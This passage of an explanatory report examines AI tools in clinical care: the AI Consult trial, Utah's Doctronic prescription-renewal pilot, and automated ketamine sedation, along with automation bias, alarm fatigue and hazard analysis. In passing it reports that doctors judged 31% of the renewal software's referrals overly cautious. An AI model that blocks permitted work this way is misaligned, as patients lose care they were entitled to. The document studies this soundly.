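Agweyu and colleagues planned a trial large enough to detect a drop in failures from 2% to 1%. They report that two independent academics later estimated that detecting a modest difference in rare events, such as deaths and hospital admissions, would take more than 100,000 patients. The team decided not to extend the trial.

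Advice on sedation might be easier to test. Brief falls in oxygen are much more common than deaths, so a trial of a few hundred patients could detect an effect on oxygen levels from a tool that reminded providers of the steps they missed in the Kenyan ketamine pilot. Detecting an effect on deaths would take far more patients. The AI Consult trial cannot replace such a study, because it excluded anyone who needed emergency stabilisation or immediate referral on arrival.

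### Harm from the advice, and from ignoring it

The trial recorded 27 hospital admissions and six deaths, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues describe the tool as safe in their summary, but in their discussion they write that the trial was too small to detect rare, severe harm, and that the lack of a difference between the groups does not show that they were equally safe.

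The panel that reviewed the 1,000 red warnings judged 918 of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. It judged the officers' decisions to follow or disregard the advice justified in only 284 cases. An officer who can overrule the software therefore provides some protection against the 42 unsafe or inappropriate recommendations, but also rejects good advice. Acting alone, the software would have carried out all 1,000 recommendations, including those 42.

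Korom and colleagues consider two deaths in the earlier study potentially preventable, and in both cases the officer missed or may have missed warnings from AI Consult. The first patient, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, saw an officer who did not have the tool. It was running in the background for comparison and produced several red warnings about the heart and lungs, which the officer could not see. The second patient was a baby with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen, whose officer did have the tool. It recommended oxygen and another check of the baby's breathing, but this was early in the study, when red warnings did not always appear on the screen, and nobody knows whether the officer saw the warnings.

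Both studies used GPT-4o, now an old model, and Agweyu and colleagues expect newer ones to reason better. A better model should give fewer unsafe recommendations, but officers could still leave its advice unread, and better advice would still do little for patients with colds.

### Simulated patients

Trials with real patients are still scarce in poorer countries. Agweyu and colleagues write that most of the evidence for language models in low-resource settings comes from computer-based tests. One study they cite compared models with clinicians on written cases from Kenya.

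*On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* (2026) describes a system that goes beyond written cases by having one language model play the doctor and another play the patient. The patient model is given only a case file, with details such as the main complaint, a summary of the history and sometimes a list of medicines, and is instructed not to invent symptoms. This is a fair way to test whether the doctor model asks sensible questions and reaches the recorded diagnosis.

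FractureAgent, an AI system for fracture care, reportedly handled 210 simulated patients in a 2026 study. If about 1% had urgent nerve or blood-vessel problems, as in the British trial of children's wrist fractures, the study would include only about two of these cases, which are among those that matter most.

More simulated patients could solve that problem but not some others. A case file states that the hand is cold, whereas in a clinic someone has to touch the hand and notice. Real patients forget that they take a blood thinner, or falsely say they have not eaten because they fear being sent away. A conversation between two programs can show that the "doctor" chose 60 mg of ketamine, but not what would happen if the patient's jaw fell back and blocked the airway two minutes later.

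### Prescriptions without a doctor

AI Consult left every decision to the officer, and Kenya's medical device regulator decided that the tool fell outside its remit. In January 2026, the American state of Utah began a pilot of software that comes closer to acting alone. The software, made by a company called Doctronic, renews prescriptions. It is permitted to do so for 192 drugs, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*.

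The software can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. Doctronic also excluded all injectable drugs for safety. Before each renewal, the software checks the medicine, side effects, allergies, interactions with other drugs, and whether the treatment is still working. It must pass the case to a doctor if the answers conflict, the case is complicated or the guidelines do not cover it. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor at any time.

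The pilot has three phases, which the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) sets out:

1. A doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. The software issues the renewal, and a doctor reviews it soon afterwards.
3. The software issues the renewal, and doctors check a random sample.

According to the commentary, the doctors' initial review was to cover the first 250 patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, and that in the second phase the company will check 10% of cases.

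Fierce Healthcare also reports the results of the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the rest, the doctor asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases where the software recommended it. This way of counting favors the software, because a second opinion could turn a disagreement into an agreement, while renewals that the first doctor approved apparently did not get a second review. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review.

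The software referred the other 28% of cases to a doctor instead of renewing. The doctors thought 31% of these referrals were overly cautious, and one of the company's founders said it could adjust the software to approve more renewals. This would save some patients trouble, but the software would probably also approve some renewals that a doctor should stop, so the earlier agreement rates would no longer apply.

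Agreement is a limited measure, because a doctor and a program can make the same mistake. The company's case for the pilot had also rested on agreement. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) describes a Doctronic study in which the software reached the same diagnosis as clinicians in four out of five urgent online consultations, and a compatible treatment plan in 99%. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents after about three months, but no robust evidence of benefit either. Outside testers who tried to misuse the software had found possible weaknesses, which the office thought unlikely to harm ordinary users.

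### The medical board's objection

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter that April asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They objected that they had learned of it only after it went live. They also argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because someone has to reassess the dose, the side effects and whether the drug still works. Without that reassessment, they argued, a patient who keeps renewing could stay on a poor treatment for months or years.

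The state refused the next day. It argued mainly that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the usual standard of care. It added that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and offered to share the results with the board. The two sides have since formed a joint working group.

The state's answer is convincing for the first phase. It is much less relevant to the second and third, in which patients will receive drugs that no doctor has approved. Only those two phases would justify calling the software autonomous. The board offered no evidence that doctors, when they renew prescriptions themselves, reassess patients as carefully as its letter describes.

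The legal arrangement is relevant to anyone who wants to test a sedation machine. According to the commentary, Utah agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lasts 12 months, requires monthly reports, preserves patients' right to sue, and lets the state end the pilot at any time. Doctronic must report any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". Some harm could go unreported, because a patient whose kidneys slowly get worse may never connect the damage to a renewal or tell the company.

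### A renewal and a sedative dose

Utah's office has itself considered how risk differs between emergency, urgent and chronic care, in a *Policy Memorandum* (2026) about whether Doctronic should have to consult patients' existing health records. The contrast is sharper still between a renewed tablet and the ketamine for the patient with the broken wrist:

| | Renewing a tablet | Injecting a sedative |
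|---|---|---|
| Experience with the drug | The patient already takes it | The patient may never have had it |
| Time between decision and drug | Usually hours or days | Seconds |
| Time to serious harm | Usually days to months | Minutes |
| Who could notice a mistake | Patient, pharmacist or doctor | Whoever is in the room |
| How to correct it | Cancel the renewal or stop the tablets | Support breathing until the drug wears off |
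| If the machine declines | A doctor reviews the request | The patient may face a three-hour journey |

The same error rate can lead to very different rates of harm, depending on how many errors people catch in time. Suppose an AI system that renews prescriptions and one that gives sedatives each make a dangerous decision once in 100 patients. If patients, pharmacists and doctors catch nine in ten of the bad renewals before they do harm, one patient in 1,000 is harmed. If the clinical officer catches only half of the bad sedative doses in time, one in 200 is harmed.

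The second phase of the Utah pilot, in which doctors review renewals after the AI issues them, has no useful equivalent for sedation. A doctor who spots a bad renewal later that day can still phone the pharmacy, but reviewing a ketamine dose hours after it was given is too late to protect the patient. A sedation machine would have to go straight from needing approval before each dose to giving the drug by itself, with someone in the room ready to intervene. Even a perfect result in the Utah pilot can't show whether that step is safe.

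The contrast has exceptions on both sides. Some blood-pressure drugs can harm an unborn child, so renewing one for a woman who has just become pregnant could do lasting damage. Refusing a renewal can also be dangerous if the patient suddenly stops a drug their body depends on. In fracture care, several decisions can wait or be changed. The officer can look at an X-ray again, a distant specialist can review it the next morning, and a closed fracture in a warm hand with normal feeling can usually stay in a splint overnight. For those decisions, the machine could act first and a doctor could check its work later, much as Utah plans to do. The clinic would need a way to reach the patient if the doctor disagreed.

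## What studies of human supervision show

If a machine gives sedatives by itself, someone has to be ready to notice that the patient is in trouble, decide what to do, and perform the rescue. A doctor in a distant city can do the first two over a video link, as long as the link works, but the rescue needs a trained person in the room. A developer who promises "human oversight" may have arranged for the remote doctor but not for the person in the room.

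### What the standards require

*International Standards for a Safe Practice of Anesthesia* (2018), published by the World Health Organization and the World Federation of Societies of Anaesthesiologists, sets minimum requirements for every clinic and hospital in the world. Each patient needs a trained anaesthesia provider who looks after nobody else and stays in the room until the patient regains consciousness or another trained worker takes over. The same rules apply to moderate and deep sedation as to general anaesthesia, because it is hard to judge how deeply a patient is sedated. They also cover ketamine given for surgery.

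In *The SAFE-T Summit and the International Standards for a Safe Practice* (2019), Merry, Johnson and colleagues consider it unacceptable for one anaesthesiologist to run several operating rooms at once with no other providers. They also see little value in electronic monitoring without a trained professional present. One doctor could therefore supervise ten clinics by video only if each clinic had its own trained provider.

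American guidance requires one person to monitor the sedated patient while another performs the procedure. Under *Practice Guidelines for Moderate Procedural Sedation and Analgesia 2018* (2018), the person monitoring must be able to recognise when the airway is blocked or breathing has stopped, and may help only with minor tasks that can be interrupted. Someone in the room must be able to open the airway and ventilate the patient, and someone with advanced life support skills must be immediately available. For deep sedation, the American Society of Anesthesiologists wants the person who gives the drug and monitors the patient to do nothing else. A clinical officer who sedates a patient and then sets the wrist without help would break the rules for both moderate and deep sedation.

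These requirements rest more on physiology and experience than on trials. The American task force found too little research to show whether having someone present who can ventilate the patient improves outcomes. Green and colleagues cite a systematic review that found no controlled trials comparing sedation outcomes between providers with different levels of competence. The lack of trials isn't a reason to drop the requirement, since no ethics committee would let researchers randomise patients to sedation without a rescuer present. But it leaves open how much training the rescuer needs, which staff at a small clinic would most want to know. The American guidelines exclude automated sedative delivery systems, so they don't address whether a pump could do part of the work of monitoring the patient.

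### When there is no anaesthetist

Where no anaesthesiologist works locally, the international standards put the most qualified person available in charge. They still require, at a minimum, formal training in a nationally accredited programme, and a five-day ketamine course would be unlikely to qualify. A clinic that cannot meet the minimum standards should give anaesthesia only for procedures needed immediately to save a life or limb.

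Under this rule, the clinic should not sedate the patient with the broken wrist if the hand is warm and has normal feeling, but sedation could be justified to save a hand that is cold and white. The standards do not apply to superficial procedures done under injected local anaesthetic while the patient is awake. A haematoma block comes close to that description, which is another reason to consider it first.

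Green and colleagues give more weight to the harms of delay, which they say can prolong pain, worsen the injury and make families lose working days, particularly where anaesthesia staff are scarce. They rate the evidence for this as low quality. Their argument supports sedation by a competent practitioner who is not an anaesthetist, but it offers less support for sedation by a machine whose supervisor has never ventilated a patient.

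In New South Wales, Australia, the Agency for Clinical Innovation's *Minimum standards for safe procedural sedation* also require that staff aiming for moderate or deep sedation have access to help from an anaesthetist, a critical care practitioner or a rapid response team. A hospital three hours away would not meet this requirement.

### Following wrong advice

Penda's clinical officers often disregarded good advice. Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake of following a machine when it is wrong, which is known as automation bias. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study in which Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to diagnose written cases with help from AI models, some of them deliberately biased. The clinicians were right about 73% of the time without help. Biased advice lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points, or by 9 points if the software also showed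 a visual explanation. Explaining a recommended dose on screen may therefore do little to help an officer spot a wrong dose.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gives an idea of how often people abandon a correct judgement. Medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. The important threshold was 25%. In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, the experts moved their estimate across this threshold to agree with the advice. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and gave up a correct answer in the other 38, about 7% of all the assessments with AI. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it seemed to make them larger.

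A crossover trial of software for lung pathology found much less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the software was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and that pathologists lost accuracy by adopting its error in 12 of those, or about one in ten. A web-based study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), also reports both a benefit and a drawback.

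None of these studies involved sedation. A pathologist can look at a slide again, but an officer who approves 600 mg of ketamine instead of 60 mg has only the few seconds before the injection to reconsider. A developer could make the machine ask for the officer's dose before displaying its own, so that a tenfold difference would stand out. This would not remove the problem, because the experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* also gave their own answers first and still switched to wrong ones.

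### Alarms that nobody answers

A machine can monitor every breath, but its warnings are useful only if someone responds, and staff learn not to respond when false alarms are frequent. Drew and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded the monitors in five American intensive care units for 31 days. The 461 patients set off more than 2.5 million alarms, including silent ones. The researchers reviewed 12,671 alarms that signalled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89% of them false.

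Sedation for a fracture is much shorter than a stay in intensive care, so staff would hear fewer alarms. But movement while the bone is pulled into place and a sensitive capnograph, as in the study of 101 sedated children, could still cause many alarms. The SEDASYS alarm study stopped after 51 patients, too early to show how well staff with training would cope.

The international standards require alarms loud enough to hear throughout the operating room, but they don't yet require capnography during sedation. WFSA's *Standards, Guidelines & Specifications* lists it as "recommended", one level below mandatory, until robust and affordable devices are available. Lifebox (2024), the oximeter charity, called for making it mandatory. The argument for requiring it is even stronger when a machine doses sedatives by itself, because the officer may be looking at the wrist instead of the patient's breathing.

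### Losing skills

People may get worse at a job after a machine has done it well for months. The best-known evidence is a Polish study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. It covered 19 experienced doctors at four centres that introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel, and compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before and the three months after it arrived.

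| | Before the software arrived | After |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies without AI | 795 | 648 |
| At least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) found | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Average number of advanced adenomas per patient | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Cancer found | 6 patients | 8 patients |

The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the drop. But the study was not randomised, and the patients in the two periods differed in age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues still found an effect after adjusting for such differences.

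Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent examining the bowel, which strongly affects how many growths they find. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025), suggests that a heavier workload could explain the drop in detection. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, even though the second figure leaves out the first 100 at each centre after the software arrived. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades, so the doctors may instead have looked less carefully on days when the software was off.

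Either explanation would be a concern in a clinic. An officer who has relied on a pump for months may watch the patient's chest less closely on the day the capnograph breaks. Rescue skills are more likely to decline, because officers already use them seldom and a machine that prevents most breathing problems also removes most chances to practise with a bag and mask. The clinic would need regular manikin practice and a rule that nobody gives sedation if their last test was too long ago.

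### How long the patient has

When breathing stops, the body uses up the oxygen already in the lungs and blood. A rough estimate of the time until blood oxygen falls to 90% is:

time = (V × (F − 0.08) + B) / U

V is the volume of gas left in the lungs after a normal breath out, and F is the fraction of it that is oxygen. When blood oxygen reaches 90%, that fraction is about 0.08. B is the oxygen the blood has given up by then, and U is the oxygen the body uses each minute.

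For the 60 kg patient, suppose that V is 1,800 ml, B is 80 ml and U is 200 ml per minute. For a 15 kg child, suppose they are 375, 15 and 90. F is about 0.13 when the patient breathes ordinary air, 0.30 with oxygen through prongs in the nose, and 0.88 after several minutes of pure oxygen through a tight mask. (These are round numbers for healthy people.) The times are:

| Before breathing stopped | 60 kg adult | 15 kg child |
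|---|---|---|
| Ordinary air | 51 seconds | 23 seconds |
| Oxygen through the nose | 143 seconds | 65 seconds |
| Pure oxygen through a tight mask | 456 seconds | 210 seconds |

The longest adult time is close to the eight minutes that anaesthesia textbooks usually give. Children have less time because they use nearly twice as much oxygen for their weight as adults. People who are obese, pregnant or feverish, or who have lung disease, also have less time.

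A blood oxygen level of 90% does not itself injure the patient, but the level then falls quickly. By the same calculation, it reaches 60% about two minutes later in the adult and less than a minute later in the child. At 60%, the heart may soon slow or stop.

The response also takes time. These figures are guesses, and a developer should measure them in real clinics:

| Step | Trained person beside the patient's head | Distant doctor guides the officer |
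|---|---|---|
| Capnograph raises the alarm | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Someone responds, or the call connects | 5 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Decide what is wrong | 5 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Open the airway and give the first breath | 20 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Total | 50 seconds | 100 seconds |

With oxygen through the nose, the adult gets a breath in time whether a trained person is beside them or the officer waits for the doctor's instructions. The child gets one with 15 seconds to spare in the first case, but 35 seconds too late in the second. Without extra oxygen, the trained person barely gives the adult a breath in time and is too late for the child. An oximeter would warn later, leaving even less time, and a finger sensor can add another half-minute of delay.

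Giving oxygen before the sedative gains more time than a faster video link would. The person in the room should start ventilating the patient before calling the doctor, so that person needs enough training to make the first decision alone as well as carry it out.

Most patients given ketamine would never face these deadlines. But in the few who develop laryngospasm, the first squeeze of the bag may not get air past the closed vocal cords.

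### One doctor for several clinics

*Transcontinental anaesthesia* (Hemmerling and colleagues, 2013) describes 20 patients who had thyroid surgery in Pisa while a team in Montreal controlled their anaesthetic drugs over an ordinary internet connection. Remote control worked for all 20, but staff in Pisa still had to look after the patients' airways. The study supports remote dosing where a skilled team is already in the room, and a small clinic does not have such a team.

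A remote doctor would probably also cover several clinics. As an illustration, suppose one doctor supervises ten sedations at once, each lasting 20 minutes, and 5% of patients need the doctor's help for five minutes. Each patient then has a 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025 chance per minute of needing help. While the doctor is helping one patient, the chance that at least one of the other nine also needs help is:

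1 − exp(−9 × 0.0025 × 5) = 11%

With other numbers of patients, the chance would be:

| Sedations at the same time | Chance that a second patient needs help during a five-minute emergency |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1% |
| 5 | 5% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 20 | 21% |

The assumed 5% is plausible for problems that need some response. The Patient Safety Movement Foundation's *APSS Moderate Sedation* reports low blood oxygen in 1.7 to 4.7% of moderate sedations. Problems that need assisted ventilation are much rarer. *Monitoring the Depth of Sedation During Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* cites a review of more than 36,000 endoscopies in which nurses gave propofol. Fewer than 0.2% of patients had events, such as stopped breathing, that needed assisted ventilation. At that rate, the 11% would fall to about 0.5%. But the nurses worked in endoscopy units, and a small clinic might have more emergencies.

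The doctor's workload would also depend on the alarms. If the capnographs alerted the doctor to every episode of weak breathing, at the rate seen in the study of 101 children, and each alert took only one minute to handle, another would arrive during about a third of them. The machine would have to filter the alarms, and it could suppress some real ones.

The chance of a second emergency during the first depends on how many patients are sedated at the same moment, not on how many clinics the doctor covers. If ten clinics each sedated one patient at a random time in an eight-hour day, that chance would again be only about 0.5%. This calculation assumes that emergencies are independent, but a storm that cuts the power or the phone network could affect several clinics at once and leave the doctor unable to reach any of them.

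### The case for less supervision

The strongest reason to relax the staffing rules is the shortage of staff. If every sedation requires someone whose only job is to watch the patient, a clinic with one officer cannot sedate anyone and will go back to holding some patients down. People also get tired and look away, while the closed-loop system in the Indian trial performed consistently across six hospitals.

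Adding a doctor does not always improve on a good program. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, but did not clearly outperform the AI alone. In an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, giving doctors access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, though GPT-4 did well by itself.

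These arguments are fairly convincing about noticing deterioration. A capnograph measures every breath equally well at any hour, which an officer who is pulling on a wrist cannot do. But the capnograph can slip off or become blocked, and according to the international standards, watching the patient may reveal deterioration before the equipment does. So a machine could do most of the routine watching if someone nearby also checks the patient.

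The case for having a doctor decide depends on the decision. SEDASYS paused propofol by a simple rule when blood oxygen fell, and no doctor could have done this faster. The trials by Everett, Goh and their colleagues tested diagnosis, so they provide little evidence on whether software can tell laryngospasm from a slipped sensor in ten seconds. A remote doctor would be most useful before the sedative is injected, when there is time to look at the X-ray, ask about the patient's illnesses and suggest a haematoma block instead. One doctor could do this for many clinics, because a patient in a splint can usually wait 20 minutes for an answer.

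The case for the machine fails when a patient needs rescue, because a ventilator can push air into a mask but someone has to hold the mask in place and keep the airway open. A tired officer may do this badly, but if the officer is absent, nobody does it. The staff shortage that makes a machine more attractive also makes it more likely that nobody will be there to rescue the patient.

Automation could still help by freeing the officer's hands. If a pump gave the ketamine and a frame held the wrist, the officer could sit by the patient's head with the mask within reach. The two-person mask technique from the Kenyan course would need a helper, who could be a nurse's aide like those trained in the pilot.

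## Hazard analysis and the safety case

A hazard is a state of the system or its surroundings that can lead to harm, such as an empty oxygen cylinder or a syringe that holds ten times the intended dose. A trained officer sitting by the patient's head can deal with many problems but may not be prepared for these. Engineers look for hazards before a machine treats any patient, then explain in a safety case why they believe the remaining risk is acceptable.

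### How engineers find hazards

The work usually has five stages, which the ketamine injection can illustrate:

1. List the ways each step can fail. Engineers ask what would happen if someone skipped the step, did it too early or too late, or did too much or too little. "Inject 60 mg" could become 6 mg, 600 mg, or a second 60 mg a minute after the first.
2. Trace causes and effects. Working forwards from a failure shows what harm it could do. A fault tree works backwards. It starts with the harm, such as a patient without oxygen, and branches into the combinations of faults that could cause it.
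3. Rate the risk, by how bad the harm would be and how often it would happen.
4. Add safeguards. The best ones remove the hazard, for example by stocking only one strength of ketamine. A pump that refuses an excessive dose is the next best. Warnings and instructions are the weakest, because a tired person has to read and follow them.
5. Check whether the safeguards could fail together, and whether any of them creates a new hazard.

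Engineers often rate a risk by multiplying the chance of a dangerous situation by the chance that it leads to harm. At the outage rate in the Nigerian facilities, the power would fail during about one in 23 half-hour sedations. If the failure stopped the oxygen concentrator and one in 100 of those patients came to harm, the risk would be about one in 2,300 sedations. A battery that worked nine times out of ten would cut this to one in 23,000. Like many numbers in an early analysis, the one in 100 and the nine in ten are guesses that a developer would have to replace with measurements.

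### Nine hazards for one patient

For the patient with the broken wrist, part of the list might look like this:

| Hazard | Possible harm | Safeguard | How the safeguard could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight: the officer enters 132, the weight in pounds | More than double the dose | A scale connected to the pump, and a maximum dose | The scale is broken, or an adult maximum lets through an overdose for a child |
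| Wrong drug strength | Up to ten times the dose | One strength in stock, and a barcode check | The label is wrong |
| Misplaced needle | The drug collects under the skin and acts late, perhaps on top of a second dose | Flush the needle with salt water first, and check it again before a second dose | The needle slips out after the check |
| Vomiting | Vomit enters the lungs | Local anaesthetic instead of sedation, or suction and someone to turn the head | The officer has both hands on the wrist |
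| Pulse oximeter error, from dark skin or cold fingers | Nobody notices that blood oxygen is low | Capnography, and an officer who watches the chest | The capnograph slips off while the officer is looking at the wrist |
| Empty oxygen cylinder | Less time for a rescue | A pump that starts only if oxygen is flowing | The cylinder runs out halfway through |
| Power cut | The concentrator, suction and monitor stop together | Batteries, a spare cylinder and hand-operated suction | The batteries are old |
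| Lost connection | The distant doctor can no longer help | Staff who can stop the drug and ventilate the patient without advice | Staff have got used to waiting for the doctor |
| Bone pulled the wrong way | Damage to a nerve or artery | A limit on force, and checks of the X-ray and the pulse | Someone has flipped the X-ray image, and the sedated patient cannot report a numb hand |

The safeguards in these rows are less independent than they look. If the oxygen, suction and monitor all run on the same power supply, one power cut disables all three. Several other safeguards depend on the same officer, who cannot turn the patient's head, squeeze the suction bulb and hold the wrist at once.

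Safeguards can also lead staff to work around them. Suppose the pump won't start without oxygen and the clinic has none that day. The designers intended the officer to refer the patient, but if the patient is in pain and the hospital is three hours away, the officer may instead inject the ketamine by hand, without the pump's dose limit or alarms. The developer should find out what staff do when the pump won't start, because a safeguard that they often bypass may do more harm than good.

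### Six millilitres from the wrong vial

Manufacturers sell ketamine in several strengths, including 10, 50 and 100 mg per millilitre. The patient's 60 mg dose is 6 ml at 10 mg per millilitre. If the officer draws 6 ml from a 100 mg per millilitre vial by mistake, the patient gets 600 mg, or 10 mg per kilogram. The pump would deliver exactly 6 ml and record a dose of 60 mg, so nobody could find the error by reading its log.

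Ketamine has a wider safety margin than most sedatives. For example, a woman in the Kenyan pilot who received 2,000 mg slept for six hours. But a large dose given quickly can temporarily stop a patient's breathing. A trance that lasts for hours also gives the patient more time to vomit or block their airway, so someone has to stay with them throughout.

The mistake could begin well before the injection. The supplier may have sent a different strength when the usual one ran out, or two vials may look alike. Someone may have filled the syringe that morning and labelled it wrongly.

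Suppose the syringe contains the wrong strength once in 200 injections. A barcode scanner catches 95% of these errors, and a nurse's aide who reads the label aloud catches 80%. If the two checks fail independently, an overdose reaches a patient once in 20,000 injections:

0.005 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.00005

But both checks rely on the label. If one in ten of the errors comes from a wrong label, neither check can catch it, and the rate becomes:

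0.005 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.2) = 0.000545

This is about one in 1,800, or 11 times the first estimate. Engineers call a shared weakness like this a common cause. Adding a third person to read the same label would barely help.

A safeguard that did not depend on the label would help more. The pump could inject 1 ml and wait a minute or two. At the right strength that is 10 mg, which would do little more than dull the pain. If the drug were the wrong strength, the patient would receive 100 mg and enter a trance, and the officer would know to stop. That dose is still below the 120 mg the Kenyan protocol would start with. This method would need testing and would not suit injection into muscle, where ketamine takes longer to act.

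### An oximeter that reads too high

A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through the finger and estimates blood oxygen from how much of each the pulsing blood absorbs. Skin pigment can affect the estimate, which tends to be too high in people with darker skin. In 2020 Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported that oximeters missed low blood oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. A machine for African clinics would therefore rely on a sensor that is less accurate for most of its patients.

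SEDASYS paused propofol when the oximeter reading fell to 92%. If the oximeter reads 3 points too high, the patient's true blood oxygen is 89% by then. If breathing stops completely, this error delays the pause by only about 12 seconds, because the estimate used for rescue times has blood oxygen in the 60 kg adult falling from 90% to 60% in about two minutes, or 15 points a minute.

Slow, shallow breathing could be worse, because if blood oxygen falls slowly to 90% and stays there, the oximeter shows 93% and the machine never pauses the drug.

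The oximeter's error varies between people, so subtracting 3 points from every reading would not correct it and would cause more false alarms for people whose readings were already correct. The developer should test the oximeter on people like the clinic's patients and also use capnography, which skin colour does not affect. Little blood flows through cold fingers, so the oximeter may give a wrong reading or none. The officer can warm the hand or move the sensor to an ear, but the machine must stop giving the drug if the reading is missing.

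The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) advises manufacturers to measure a sensor's accuracy across all the patients the device is intended to treat. It warns that oximeters can become less accurate when blood oxygen is low, which is when their accuracy matters most to a sedation system. It adds that a sensor accurate enough for a stand-alone monitor can still be too inaccurate to control a machine.

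### What the standards require

ISO 14971, from the International Organization for Standardization, is the main standard for managing the risks of medical devices. It requires a manufacturer to identify hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, reduce them, and keep monitoring them after the product goes on sale. The standard leaves the manufacturer to decide how much risk is acceptable and to justify that decision, so two companies could both follow it and disagree about whether the same sedation pump is safe enough.

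Learned software makes the estimates harder. An engineer can list the ways a valve might stick and test how often it does. But software trained on examples can fail because a patient differs from the people in its training data, even when no part is broken, and nobody can list all such patients in advance.

A second standard, IEC 60601-1-10, applies to controllers that measure something in the patient and adjust the treatment by themselves. In the latest consolidated version, *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) warns that classical software validation may not show that these controllers are safe in all conditions. The standard covers how developers specify and test the controller, how they deal with disturbances, and how the device logs data and raises alarms.

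The standard's scope includes neural networks, the type of software behind most recent AI. But the standard dates from 2007, with amendments in 2013 and 2020, and including them does not settle how to prove that one is safe. Much of a fracture-care machine would also fall outside the scope, because software that reads X-rays is not a controller, and a pump that gives one dose of ketamine by weight takes no measurements from the patient.

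The FDA's guidance, which is not binding, recommends both standards or an equivalent method. It divides hazards into those that come from the patient, the device and the user. Several of its recommendations would suit the machine well:

- Count the drug that the patient has received but not yet responded to when limiting the dose. This would help to prevent the deepening of sedation after the pull.
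- Consider how faults could interact, as well as each fault alone.
- Record what the device and the user did, so that investigators can find the cause of an accident.
- When designing a fallback mode (what the machine does after it detects a fault), allow for how long the user needs to react.

In one of the FDA's examples, if a sensor comes off, the device can warn the user and continue giving the drug at a preset rate. Like the Japanese system's rules, this suits surgery, but it would be dangerous in the clinic. If the patient is breathing unaided, the device should stop the drug instead.

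The guidance also describes how automation can hide a problem. A device that keeps a measurement steady may prevent the alarm that would have alerted a nurse. SEDASYS could have prevented such an alarm by increasing the oxygen supply as blood oxygen fell. A machine with this feature should alert the officer when the patient needs more and more oxygen.

The FDA asks manufacturers that use machine learning to discuss their plans with the agency, describe the model and its training, and explain how the people in the data represent the intended patients, but it gives no specific design recommendations. A company with data only from American hospitals would find it hard to explain how those data represent patients at a clinic in rural Uganda.

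### Automated infusion in an English hospital

The most relevant study of how to assure such a machine comes from intensive care. In *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Sujan, White and colleagues (2022) interviewed 26 people about an imagined pump that adjusts insulin by itself. Four were patients and 13 were staff from an English hospital with a 16-bed intensive care unit, and the others were five technology developers and four regulators from elsewhere.

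The interviews used the case of a 68-year-old patient with diabetes and sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At present, a nurse checks about 70 pieces of information by hand, starts the insulin pump and adjusts it as the patient's blood sugar changes. In the automated version, the pump checks barcodes, programs itself and starts without final human confirmation. In the autonomous version, it also chooses a treatment protocol and adjusts the insulin continuously, within fixed limits.

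The patients were generally positive, but all four valued the company of nurses. One thought that many people would accept the pump simply because the National Health Service had approved it. Such trust would make a machine easier to introduce, but it isn't evidence that the machine is safe. Patients at a rural clinic may feel even less able to refuse.

Staff wanted to keep their core skills, to be able to override the pump, and to know what it was doing. They also worried that colleagues would trust it too much. One asked what the pump would do if the insulin had reached its usual maximum and the blood sugar was still very high. It could keep increasing the dose or treat the high reading as a sign that something else was wrong. The same question applies to a ketamine pump. If a second dose has no effect, the needle has probably slipped out, and a third dose could be a serious mistake.

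The pump might also save less time than its makers expect. One nurse said it would free up only seconds, because nurses already adjust the pumps while assessing the patient. Sujan similarly says that a nurse who checks a pump also finds out how the patient feels. A pump that never needs adjusting removes one reason to go to the bedside.
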